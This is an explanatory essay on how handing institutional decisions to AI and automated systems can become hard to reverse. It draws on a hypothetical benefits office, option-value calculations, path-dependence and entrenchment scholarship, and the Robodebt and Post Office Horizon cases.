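# Irreversibility in handing institutional decisions over to AI systems: definitions and indicators

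## What makes a change in an institution irreversible

Governments, courts and companies have begun to give AI systems decisions that officials, judges and managers used to make. The systems' output ranges from advice that a person can ignore to rulings that no person has read. An institution that hands over its decisions may be unable to reclaim them years later, even if everyone in charge wants to. Some researchers fear that this could happen in so many institutions that humanity permanently loses control of its affairs. Such a handover is usually called "irreversible", but people use the word both for a law that is hard to repeal and for a workforce that has lost its skills, although the two conditions are different and need different remedies.

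An institutional decision is one that someone makes in the name of an organisation with authority over others, such as a benefits ruling, a court judgment or a company's contract.

### One office, five years

A hypothetical office rules on 200,000 disability benefit claims a year and has 400 caseworkers. In its first year with AI, the system reads each file and recommends an answer, and a caseworker writes the decision. In the third year, the system writes the decision and a caseworker reviews it before the letter goes out. By the fifth year, the letter goes out unread, and the office keeps 40 caseworkers to handle complaints. All three arrangements are delegation, which means giving an AI system part or all of the work of making a decision, from advising to deciding without review.

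The law has not changed in those five years. Parliament gave the director of the office the power to grant or refuse benefit, and she still holds it, so she has formal authority, which is the legal right to make or overturn a decision. She has much less effective control, which is the practical ability to change the outcome in time for the change to matter. She can order a review of any refusal, but if 40 caseworkers need eleven months to reach the file and the claimant loses her flat in the fourth month, the review comes too late to count as effective control.

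An institution can lose effective control of its decisions well before its staff stop signing them. A caseworker who, in the third year of the system's use, has three minutes for each file has no time to form her own view, so she signs decisions the system has already made. The handover therefore has no single date, and the office may be able to reverse it in the second year but not in the fifth.

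### Impossible, expensive or slow

Under the strictest definition, a change is irreversible only if nobody could undo it by any means. By that standard, the office could always eventually return to having caseworkers decide claims, because Parliament could provide the money and the director could hire 360 people. Hardly any institutional change would qualify, so the definition is nearly useless for the office as a whole, though it does fit some of its parts. If the office deletes the case notes that predate the AI system, no amount of money will restore the record of how caseworkers weighed one doctor's report against another's.

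Environmental scientists rely heavily on the word "irreversible", but they use it in different senses and often don't define it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) read 996 articles in full and found 91 in which the idea was important. Some of these used it categorically, for a final end such as extinction, while others used it relatively, for a change that nature or people cannot undo on the relevant scale of time or space. Nearly three quarters of the 91 gave no definition.

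A looser definition calls a change irreversible when undoing it would cost more than some threshold. Suppose the return to caseworkers would cost 90 million. The change is irreversible for a director who can spend only 5 million without approval, but a government in the middle of a scandal could fund the return in next year's budget, however awkwardly. A threshold is therefore informative only if it specifies who would pay. Buhr and colleagues quote two ecologists, James Miller and Brandon Bestelmeyer, who made much the same point about damaged land. They observed that whether people can restore it often depends on cost and public support as well as on the soil.

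In its sixth assessment report, the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, counts a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. Its fifth report instead compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state. Suppose an institution delegates decisions to an AI system for five years, and undoing this would take ten. Under the older definition, the change is irreversible regardless of anyone's planning horizon. Under the newer one, it is irreversible for a minister with a four-year term but reversible for someone who plans pensions over half a century.

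The climate definition has to be adapted for institutions because they do not recover by themselves. A glacier may grow back if the snow returns, but an office left alone will not replace its lost caseworkers, and those who remain will lose more of their skill. Recovery time for an institution therefore has to be measured as the time it would take with deliberate effort. That effort costs money, so time and cost have to be assessed together. A crash programme might do in two years for 200 million what ordinary recruitment would do in ten years for 90 million. Whether the office can go back can be judged only once a time limit and a budget are set.

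The environmental idea that reversing a change may take more than removing its cause applies well to institutions. Tim Lenton, a climate scientist whose definition Buhr and colleagues reproduce, calls a change irreversible if removing the original pressure fails to bring the old state back, so that recovery takes a larger push in the other direction. In the office's second year, switching off the AI system restores the old arrangement within days, because the 400 caseworkers still work there. In the fifth year, switching it off leaves 40 people to handle 200,000 claims. According to another definition that Buhr and colleagues collected, nobody can generally tell whether a system has passed such a point without prior knowledge of it, except by removing the pressure and watching. The equivalent for an office is a restoration test, in which it turns the AI system off for a trial period and measures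 how well and how soon people can do the work.

A test of that sort should compare the benefits office with how it would be now if it had never delegated its decisions, rather than with how it was before, because claims, medicine and the law change. That alternative can't be observed, but a neighbouring region that kept its caseworkers might stand in for it. A 2022 climate study in the same collection made a similar comparison between a world that overshoots its carbon budget and then removes the excess and a world that never overshoots. The study counted an aspect of the climate as restored if it ended within the normal variation of the world that never overshot.

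Buhr and colleagues think writers use the term "irreversibility" to describe a change and condemn it at the same time. They looked at a further 319 articles that mentioned irreversibility only in passing and found that 38.1% contained a warning. This habit is misleading when applied to institutions, because some changes that nobody can undo are welcome. For example, if an office shreds a card index that its staff used to favour their friends, few people will want it restored.

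### How the way back gets longer

An office can become hard to change through path dependence, a process in which earlier steps make it harder to switch to an alternative later. The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David made the idea well known in the 1980s with studies of competing technologies, including David's study of the typewriter keyboard layout. Each new user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next, so a small early lead can determine which technology prevails. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the argument to government. He treated path dependence as a social process driven by increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path increases the benefit of continuing along it, and he concluded that some courses of action become "almost impossible to reverse" once started.

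A change in an institution becomes harder to reverse as other people and organisations adapt to it. Suppose a benefits office starts using an AI system to assess claims. The IT department redesigns the claim form so that the system can read it, and doctors change their reports to match the form. The civil service college drops its course on weighing medical evidence because few recruits need it, and the tax authority starts to draw data from the system's output. Each adjustment is sensible, and nobody decides that the office should run on AI alone, but each one makes it a little harder to bring caseworkers back.

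Pierson thought politics especially prone to path dependence. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes his four reasons: political life depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, people in power can use their authority to gain more of it, and it is complex and opaque. All four apply to an office where an AI system rules on claims. Claimants who dislike the system can't switch to a rival office, as shoppers can switch products, and must persuade thousands of others before anything changes. Tribunals, surgeries and tax officials have built their routines around the system. The managers who run it also write the evaluation of it. And once caseworkers no longer rule on claims, nobody can easily see whether they would have ruled better than the system.

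The economists Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz think that most talk of lock-in proves much less than it claims. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), they separate three situations that the term covers. In the first, suppose an office chose between two equally good systems by coin toss. Nobody lost by the result. In the second, suppose the rejected system later proves better, though no one could have known. The office may regret its choice and face an expensive switch, but it made no error given what it knew. In the third, a better arrangement was feasible and people could have recognised it and moved to it, but did not. Only the third situation justifies a complaint about lock-in. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that the first two are common, but they argue that the third requires "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

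Their objection is important for AI in institutions. If the system rules on claims more accurately than caseworkers ever could, an office that cannot return to caseworkers has lost nothing it should want. Anyone who calls the arrangement a trap should describe a better alternative and give some evidence that it was feasible.

The first of two answers concerns the word "feasible". Margolis and Liebowitz judge the choice against the alternatives that exist, but delegation changes which alternatives exist. In the second year, a return to caseworkers is feasible. If the supplier triples its price in the sixth year, or the system turns out to misjudge a new illness, a return would be just as desirable but no longer available at a sensible price. An economist who counts the cost of rebuilding in the sixth year may correctly conclude that the office should keep the system, but it does not follow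 that the director should have kept it in the second year.

The other answer is about evidence. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support "in private markets", and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". In a market, somebody can get rich by leading customers away from a bad standard, but there is no such incentive to open a competing disability-benefits office. Their scepticism therefore applies more strongly to a company's purchasing decisions than to a state's rulings. The burden of proof remains, as they argue, on the person who alleges harm, but their scepticism does not show that the office could reverse the change.

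### Obstacles with owners

Nobody defends obstacles to reversal such as retraining and new software, but people do defend others. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, use "entrenchment" for anything that makes political change harder than it otherwise would be, or should be. Lawyers usually look for it in formal rules, such as the supermajorities required to amend the United States Constitution. Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians get the same result without changing those rules, by giving some people a reason to resist change and the power to do it. Their best-known case is Social Security, the American public pension. No legal barrier prevents its repeal, but the program created a large group of recipients who defend it, as Franklin Roosevelt intended when he said that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

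The benefits office's use of AI could become entrenched through law or through interests. A statute might make the system's rulings final or require a two-thirds vote to restore caseworkers. (A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, has the opposite effect.) Interests could entrench the system without any statute. The supplier has a ten-year contract to defend, the treasury has already spent the savings, and claimants with simple cases get an answer in two days instead of ten weeks. Meanwhile the caseworkers' union, which would have led the campaign for a return, has lost nine tenths of its members. Levinson and Sachs describe this weakening of opponents as one of the main techniques of entrenchment. They cite Wisconsin, where in 2011 a Republican legislature cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions but exempted all those that had endorsed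 the governor. The effect in the benefits office could be similar even if no one there intended it.

An institution is entrenched when a present majority wants to change it and cannot. Long survival alone does not show this. Laws against homicide have lasted a long time because people still want them, and nobody calls those laws entrenched. The same applies to an AI-run office that is still there after twenty years because voters like it.

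This raises a bigger problem for AI than for pensions, because people who have never met a caseworker may not want one. Levinson and Sachs take preferences as given, however they arose, so they would not call an office without caseworkers entrenched if the public did not want them, though they acknowledge that one could count the slow growth of reliance as an obstacle in its own right. Their choice is reasonable for constitutional lawyers, who need some measure of what the public wants. For someone who wants to know whether the office could go back, it is safer to record separately whether people are able to restore the old arrangement and whether anyone with the power to do so wants to.

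Saying that change is "harder" also requires a comparison. Levinson and Sachs find two in common use. The first compares the existing arrangement with a process that follows the majority more closely. The second compares the difficulty of leaving an arrangement with the difficulty of creating it. By that measure even the American Constitution may not be entrenched, since amending it is not obviously harder than adopting it was. The second comparison is more practical for an office, because both starting and ending an arrangement leave records. If the director's signature was enough to start the pilot, but ending the system takes a budget vote, a court case with the supplier and 360 new recruits, the arrangement has become entrenched.

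Irreversibility does not by itself make a change bad. Constitutions entrench rights to protect them from short-sighted majorities, and stable rules save people from constant renegotiation. A government might have honest reasons for making automated rulings hard to tamper with, such as stopping ministers from favouring their own districts. But the office that issues those rulings then cannot respond when circumstances change.

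### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists measure what is lost in an irreversible choice as option value, which is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. This form of the idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers wild land that a developer might build on. The OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions under which option value matters: the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting brings a chance to learn. This approach treats irreversibility as a measurable loss that an analyst can weigh against the gains from acting early.

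The benefits office is again the example, with invented numbers in units that combine money and the quality of rulings. Keeping the caseworkers has a value of 0. Delegating everything now yields 4 in the first period. After that, the office learns whether delegation is worth +20 or −16 over the remaining years, which are equally likely.

If nobody can undo the delegation, its expected value is 4 + ½(20) + ½(−16) = 6. Keeping the caseworkers is worth 0, so a director who had to decide immediately would delegate. If she could wait one period and learn which outcome to expect, she would give up the initial 4, but she could delegate only if the news was good and otherwise keep her caseworkers. The expected value of waiting is ½(20) + ½(0) = 10, which is 4 more than that of delegating immediately.

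If the office can undo the delegation at a cost c, delegating in the first period is worth 4 + ½(20) − ½c, or 14 − c/2. The office collects the first-period 4, keeps the gain of 20 if things go well, and pays c to avoid the loss of 16 if they go badly.

| Cost of reversal (c) | Value of delegating now | Better choice at the start | If delegation goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | Delegate | Reverse |
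| 4 | 12 | Delegate | Reverse |
| 8 | 10 | Either | Reverse |
| 12 | 8 | Wait | Reverse |
| Above 16 | 6 | Wait | Live with the loss |

Delegating is better than waiting only when c is below 8. Above 16, nobody would pay to reverse the delegation, because reversal would cost more than the harm it would end, so the case is identical to one in which reversal is impossible. Between 8 and 16, the office would still pay to reverse, so an observer would see a successful reversal and might conclude that the delegation had been safe to try. But it was a mistake to delegate before learning more, even though the decision was reversible.

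The director signed for the 6 because she mistakenly replaced an uncertain future with its average, as if she would know no more next year than she knows today. On that assumption, waiting is worth only 2 (the average of +20 and −16, collected a period late), so delegating now looks better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake. The correction is the difference between the value of waiting with the prospect of learning and the value of waiting without it, here 10 − 2 = 8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice. Subtracting 8 from the 6 that delegation seems to be worth leaves −2, which is less than the 2 from waiting.

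Irreversibility lowers the value of delegating, but doesn't by itself show that an institution should refrain. Arrow and Fisher made this point in their original paper. If delegation brought in 9 in the first period instead of the example's 4, irreversible delegation would be worth 11, and the office should go ahead even though it could never undo the step and could have learned by waiting.

All of this assumes that an office learns something by waiting, but some lessons may come only from delegating. An office that learns nothing by waiting knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth 2 and irreversible delegation, still worth 6, becomes the better choice. The economist A. Myrick Freeman raised this objection in 1984 about land development. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some building is stronger if information comes only from building, but they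 doubt that this is the usual situation. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but a botanist can study the medical uses of forest plants without anyone felling the forest.

A benefits office is partly in the botanist's position. It can run the system on old files, compare the results with what caseworkers decided and tribunals upheld, and learn the error rate before any claimant depends on the system. It can also watch what happens in other countries. But until it delegates real decisions, it cannot learn how claimants will reword their applications once they know that software reads them, or how fast caseworkers lose their skill when they stop using it. The loss of skill directly affects c.

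Even then the office need not delegate everything. Fisher and Hanemann point out that much depends on how much development it takes to produce the information. Suppose that the office hands over a share d of its claims for good, and that any share, however small, reveals the truth. The office gains 4d at first. If the news is good, it extends the system to every claim and collects 20. If the news is bad, it is stuck with a loss of 16d. The expected value is 10 − 4d. Delegating a tenth of the claims is therefore worth 9.6, compared with 6 for full delegation and 10 for learning for free. The assumption that a small trial reveals everything is weak, however. A pilot on a tenth of the claims leaves most caseworkers still handling claims, so it will show the system's errors but provide little evidence of how an office copes after its caseworkers have gone.

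### Harm that lasts and authority that does not return

Arguments about automated decisions tend to confuse two kinds of permanence. The first concerns the people affected by an office's decisions. A claimant wrongly refused in March may lose her flat in July, and her health after that. If the director switches the system off in August and reopens every file, the claimant receives her arrears, but the payment does not undo what she went through in the meantime. The strict reading of "irreversible" is the right one for such harm, however much capacity the office has to reverse its decisions.

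The other kind of irreversibility concerns who decides. An office using an AI system might wrongly refuse nobody for a decade and in that time lose everyone who knew how to judge a claim. Authority has then passed to the system, and the office may be unable to take it back, even though no claimant has suffered. In the opposite case, a system does terrible and permanent damage to claimants in six weeks, but the office drops it in the seventh and takes back the decisions because all its caseworkers are still in post.

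The distinction between lasting harm to claimants and a lasting transfer of decisions affects both evidence and remedy. Many ruined claimants are evidence that a system was harmful, but not that the institution could not abandon it. If anything, visible harm gives the institution a reason to do so. An office with no record of harm may still have lost the ability to take its decisions back. Lasting harm to claimants calls for checks before a ruling takes effect and compensation afterwards. To guard against a lasting transfer, the institution needs to keep people, skills and records in reserve during the years when nothing seems wrong. The two problems are linked, because the longer an office needs to take its decisions back, the more claimants will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

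### A working definition

The rival definitions conflict less than they seem to. Most don't specify who would pay for a reversal, when it must be complete, or what state the office would return to, and readers fill in these details without noticing. A usable definition specifies them. A transfer of decisions to an AI system is irreversible for named people if they cannot bring specified decisions back under effective human control to a given standard, by a given date, at or below a given cost, and with at least a given probability.

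For the benefits office, a testable claim would be that the director and the minister together have less than a 90% chance of getting caseworkers to decide all new disability claims within 24 months, for under 60 million, with no more successful appeals than in a region that never delegated. A recruitment record or a restoration test would provide strong evidence for or against this. The statement "The office has lost control to AI" is too vague to check in this way.

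The names matter because some actors have more power to reverse a transfer than others. Parliament may be able to reverse within five years a transfer that the director cannot reverse within one, which makes the same transfer reversible for Parliament and irreversible for her. The probability of success matters too. If a reversal is certain to work and involves a loss of 2, delegation is worth 13, compared with 10 for waiting. If the attempt has only an even chance, and failure adds no further loss but leaves the office with its loss of 16, delegation is worth 9.5 and waiting is better. The break-even chance is about 57%. An untested exit plan may therefore not justify the confidence people place in it, even if the expected loss from a successful reversal is small.

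People can choose the deadline and budget in this definition to get the answer they want, since a change is more likely to count as irreversible when the deadline is short and the budget is small. The best protection is to set both before looking at the evidence, and to base them on something outside the dispute, such as the length of the supplier's contract or the number of weeks a claimant can go without income.

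Whether the named people could reverse the change depends on their reversal capacity, which has six parts. Spending money can restore some parts faster than others, and a serious gap in one part can prevent reversal even if the other five are strong, so an average across the six would be misleading.

- Legal power: somebody must have the right to withdraw the system and to overturn its past rulings, without the consent of the supplier or of anyone else who gains from keeping it.
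- Staff: there must be enough people to carry the caseload, or a realistic way to hire them before the deadline. Forty caseworkers cannot settle 200,000 claims.
- Skills: those people must be able to judge a claim unaided. A caseworker who has spent four years approving the system's drafts may have the job title and little of the ability.
- Records: the office needs the files, the reasons behind earlier rulings and the rules that the system applied, in a form that people can read and the office owns.
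- A working substitute: forms, software, training and links to doctors and tribunals have to function without the AI system, from the first morning.
- Motive: someone with the power to order the return must want it enough to bear the expense and face down the people who prefer things as they are.

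## Robodebt and Horizon: one automated system withdrawn, one kept

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used a simple arithmetic formula to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Horizon is the accounting system that post offices in the United Kingdom have used since 1999. Neither was AI in today's sense, but both ran long enough to show what happens when an institution tries to withdraw an automated system. The Australian government withdrew Robodebt after about four and a half years, while the Post Office still uses Horizon, which it first tried to replace in 2015. Both systems ruined people's lives, so harm alone cannot explain why only one was withdrawn.

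### How averaging produced a debt

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. The tax office records what each person earned over a year. The Department of Human Services, which then ran welfare payments, compared the two sets of figures to find people who had reported too little. A mismatch was a fair reason to ask questions, but under Robodebt, if the person supplied no better information, the department assumed she had earned the year's average in each fortnight.

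Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the Australian tax year in June, she has earned A$26,000 and reported all of it correctly. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

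| For each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The errors do not cancel out over the year. Averaging understates her earnings by A$1,000 in every fortnight of work, but she drew no benefit in those fortnights, so the department had nothing to credit back to her. The method gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it suits students especially badly, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had warned about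 the method in 2017 and had thought then that officials could not possibly be using it.

The woman in the example could clear herself with payslips, if she still had them. But the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, and some people had to prove what they had earned years earlier. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a reversed burden of proof, because people had to show that they did not owe money instead of the state having to show that they did.

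According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister who oppose handing government decisions to algorithms, put the number of people at 433,000.

### From the first warnings to withdrawal

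The government had plenty of warning. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, places heavy public criticism of the scheme as early as the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that numerous Administrative Appeals Tribunal rulings had rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. Each ruling decided one person's debt and did not bind the department in the next case, so officials could cancel the debt of anyone who won and keep sending letters to everyone else.

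The government found cases in the Federal Court harder to contain, because a judge there could declare the method itself unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two such cases in 2019. In one, the department cleared Madeleine Masterton's debt before a judge could rule on it. In the other, brought for Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that averaged income could not support the debt it had claimed. About a week before the court made its order, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

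After resisting for years, the government stopped the practice almost at once. It kept comparing tax and welfare records and gave up only the inference it had drawn from them.

Refunds took longer. In May 2020 the government promised to repay about A$721 million. It settled a class action later that year for a further A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to add A$475 million.

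A Royal Commission into Robodebt, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, opened in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (July 2023), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted its central finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's published summary adds that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method got into government, but she wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), that she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

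### Whose decision is a computer's letter?

Australian law began to address decisions by computer long before Robodebt. Several statutes contain a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as that official's own. A deeming provision only establishes who made a decision, so it could not have made a debt lawful if the debt was based on an unlawful calculation.

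In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to consider a computer's output without that help. Mr Pintarich owed about A$822,000 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* describes the reply as a computer-generated letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000, "inclusive" of the estimated interest. The officer who sent it had entered data into a template whose wording he could not change. He had not read the letter before it went out, according to a case note from Primerus, a network of law firms. Mr Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money, and he paid on time. In May 2016 the tax office decided to waive only part of the interest.

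He argued that the tax office had already made its decision in the letter and could not make it again, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that they held a decision needs both a mental process of reaching it and some outward expression of it. Nobody had gone through that process, so the letter was not a decision. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, and the High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

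In *Pintarich*, the tax office could disown a letter that the taxpayer had relied on because no official had thought about the case. People usually object to this lack of thought in automated systems, but here it helped the agency. A provision deeming such letters to be decisions might have bound the office to the letter, but it would also have let the office issue them indefinitely without anyone considering the taxpayer's circumstances.

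The deeming provision in social security law does not seem to make it harder to take decisions back from a program. It permits the official to use a program but does not require her to, so she can end the arrangement on the same authority with which she began it. The provision does weaken the evidence of her effective control. Every output counts as her decision whether or not anyone has read the file, so the number of decisions made in her name does not measure how much control she actually has.

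Holmes's report made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard, *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*). The government accepted the published recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023, and a year later the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a legal framework for automated decisions across government. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act, agencies and companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer. This will help people discover that a program has decided their case, but it will not give them a new power to stop it.

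### The presumption that the computer works

Horizon reported how much money a branch should hold, and people at the Post Office acted on that figure, including by deciding whom to prosecute. The Post Office had delegated to Horizon the factual question of whether money was missing, and almost everything else followed from the answer. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to cover the shortfalls Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* reports that the authorities wrongly prosecuted and convicted around 1,000 people across the UK between 1999 and 2015; other reports give more than 900.

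A change in the rules of evidence in England and Wales made these prosecutions easier to win. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

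The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but in practice the presumption left the defendant to raise any doubt about the computer. A sub-postmaster who said the figure was wrong needed some evidence of a fault, and the best evidence was in technical records that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. If she could not get those records, the court could accept the shortfall on the screen as money missing from the till. Robodebt's targets had much the same difficulty with old payslips. In both schemes, an institution treated a computer's figure as true until the person with the least access to the records disproved it.

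In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk these had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, as The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* reports. Postmasters' convictions still stood until an appeal court set each one aside, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the convictions that met its criteria in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without an appeal. The Scottish Parliament passed its own Act soon afterwards. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

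The 2024 Act dealt with past convictions and did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, links that review directly to the Horizon convictions. In September 2026 the UK government's page was still labelled "Closed call for evidence", which GOV.UK normally replaces once a department has published its response. By then, the government that issued the call had left office.

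Restoring the pre-1999 rule might not suit newer systems. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, an academic response to the ministry, calls both that rule and the presumption outdated because police and prosecutors now use software whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can run exactly as its makers intended and still pick the wrong person at some known rate, so checking whether the computer was working properly would not reveal the error.

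### Trying to leave Horizon

The Post Office has tried to leave Horizon three times. Computer Weekly's *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step* describes the first two attempts. In 2015 the Post Office set out to move to IBM, found the move harder than expected and returned to Fujitsu. After the High Court ruling, it started to build its own replacement, New Branch IT, but abandoned it. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, told the public inquiry that the project had been "set up to fail", largely because of the decision to build the software in-house.

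Every delay to New Branch IT meant more work for Fujitsu. In a contract notice, the Post Office gave the system's lateness as the reason for one extension. In November 2025 it extended the contract, which dates from July 1999, again until 31 March 2027 for £41 million, and warned that it might need a further six to twelve months (*1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, 2025). The extension brought the contract's total value to £2,479 million, nearly three times the original value of about £847 million.

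In the same notice the Post Office explained why it could not change supplier in time. Horizon combines five systems, including banking, mails and government services, and is written in versions of programming languages that are now out of date. It said a sudden change would interrupt the service and put the data and the transfer of know-how at risk, and that no product on the market met all its needs without a lot of adaptation.

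These reasons call for some caution. Procurement law allowed the Post Office to extend the contract without a competition only if it could show technical or economic obstacles to a change, so it had a motive to describe the obstacles as large. But two failed replacements suggest that they were real, and a government spokesperson quoted by The London Economic blamed past under-investment, which implies that replacing the system came to take longer because nobody had paid for the work that would have prevented this.

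In the third attempt, Fujitsu is to hand over the running of Horizon before the replacement is ready, and the company that takes over will also build the back end of the new system. Paul Anastassi, the Post Office's technology chief, told Computer Weekly in February 2026 that Fujitsu would be gone by summer 2027 and all of Horizon by 2030. He said the platform has more than 80 components, of which Fujitsu manages only half.

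In June 2026 the Post Office signed a contract with Accenture, a consultancy, to take over Horizon's operation. At the end of that month it again postponed the contract for new branch tills, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). It signed that contract in August with OneView Commerce, a retail software company, which puts the value at £141 million before tax (OneView Commerce, 2026). The Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* announced that every supplier had signed, but the partners were still working out detailed timelines and there would be no immediate change in branches.

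If Anastassi's date holds, the Post Office will stop using Horizon about eleven years after a judge found it defective. Under the working definition, whether Horizon is irreversible depends on the deadline and the budget. In 2025 the Post Office could not have replaced it within a year at any price it thought reasonable. It may well have replaced it by 2030, but its earlier promises to do so make that far from certain.

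### Why one government could stop and the Post Office could not

Robodebt and Horizon differ on most of the six parts of reversal capacity.

| Part | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Ministers could stop it by announcement | The Post Office could let the contract lapse, but only courts or Parliament could quash convictions |
| Staff | Few extra people needed, since the department could simply raise fewer debts | No plausible number of clerks could run the network without software |
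| Skills | Officials could already work out entitlement from payslips | Much of the technical know-how sits with Fujitsu |
| Records | Tax data and fortnightly reports survived; old payslips often did not | The Post Office must move live accounts out of the old system |
| Working substitute | Ask for better evidence, or claim nothing | None ready, after two failed projects |
| Motive | Weak until the Federal Court cases | Weak while the Post Office defended the system, strong later |

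For years, the people in charge of both systems wanted to keep them. Australia's ministers had introduced Robodebt as a budget measure and were counting on the money, while the Post Office insisted in court after court that Horizon was reliable. The Australian government had lacked the motive to stop Robodebt, and once it wanted to, it did so within days. The Post Office also changed its mind and repeatedly said it wanted to leave Horizon, but it spent years failing to because it had neither a substitute nor the knowledge to build one.

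The most likely reason for the difference is that Robodebt was added to a service that could run without it, while the Post Office relies on Horizon to provide its services. When the department stopped averaging, claimants still got their benefits, and the state lost only debts it had no right to collect. If the Post Office switched off Horizon now, more than 11,500 branches would be unable to process parcels or cash withdrawals. Staff in 1998 did this work on paper or with older software, but banks and government departments have since connected their own systems to the counter. Two cases cannot prove this explanation. Horizon is also far older than Robodebt was when it ended, and it has an outside supplier. Either fact might explain much of the delay.

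An agency that uses AI to look for fraud is in roughly the same position as Australia with Robodebt, since it can stop looking for a while. The benefits office with its 200,000 claims a year is closer to the Post Office with Horizon. Somebody has to decide those claims every week, so the director cannot withdraw the system until she has a replacement.

The Post Office kept running Horizon but stopped bringing prosecutions based on it. The wrongful convictions that LBC counts end in 2015, years before any supplier agreed to take over the system. People at the Post Office regained effective control of the most damaging decision, whether to accuse somebody of a crime, without replacing any part of the software. An institution stuck with a system may still be able to change how much it trusts the output, which is often cheaper than buying a new system. This is also less secure, because the system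 still produces the figures and a later manager who is short of time can start believing them again.

Horizon is also an imperfect guide to AI because the Post Office is replacing it with other software, and nobody proposes to return to handwritten ledgers. The case shows how hard it is to leave a supplier, but it provides little evidence about whether people could resume work that software has done for a generation.

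### Sixty-one cancelled systems

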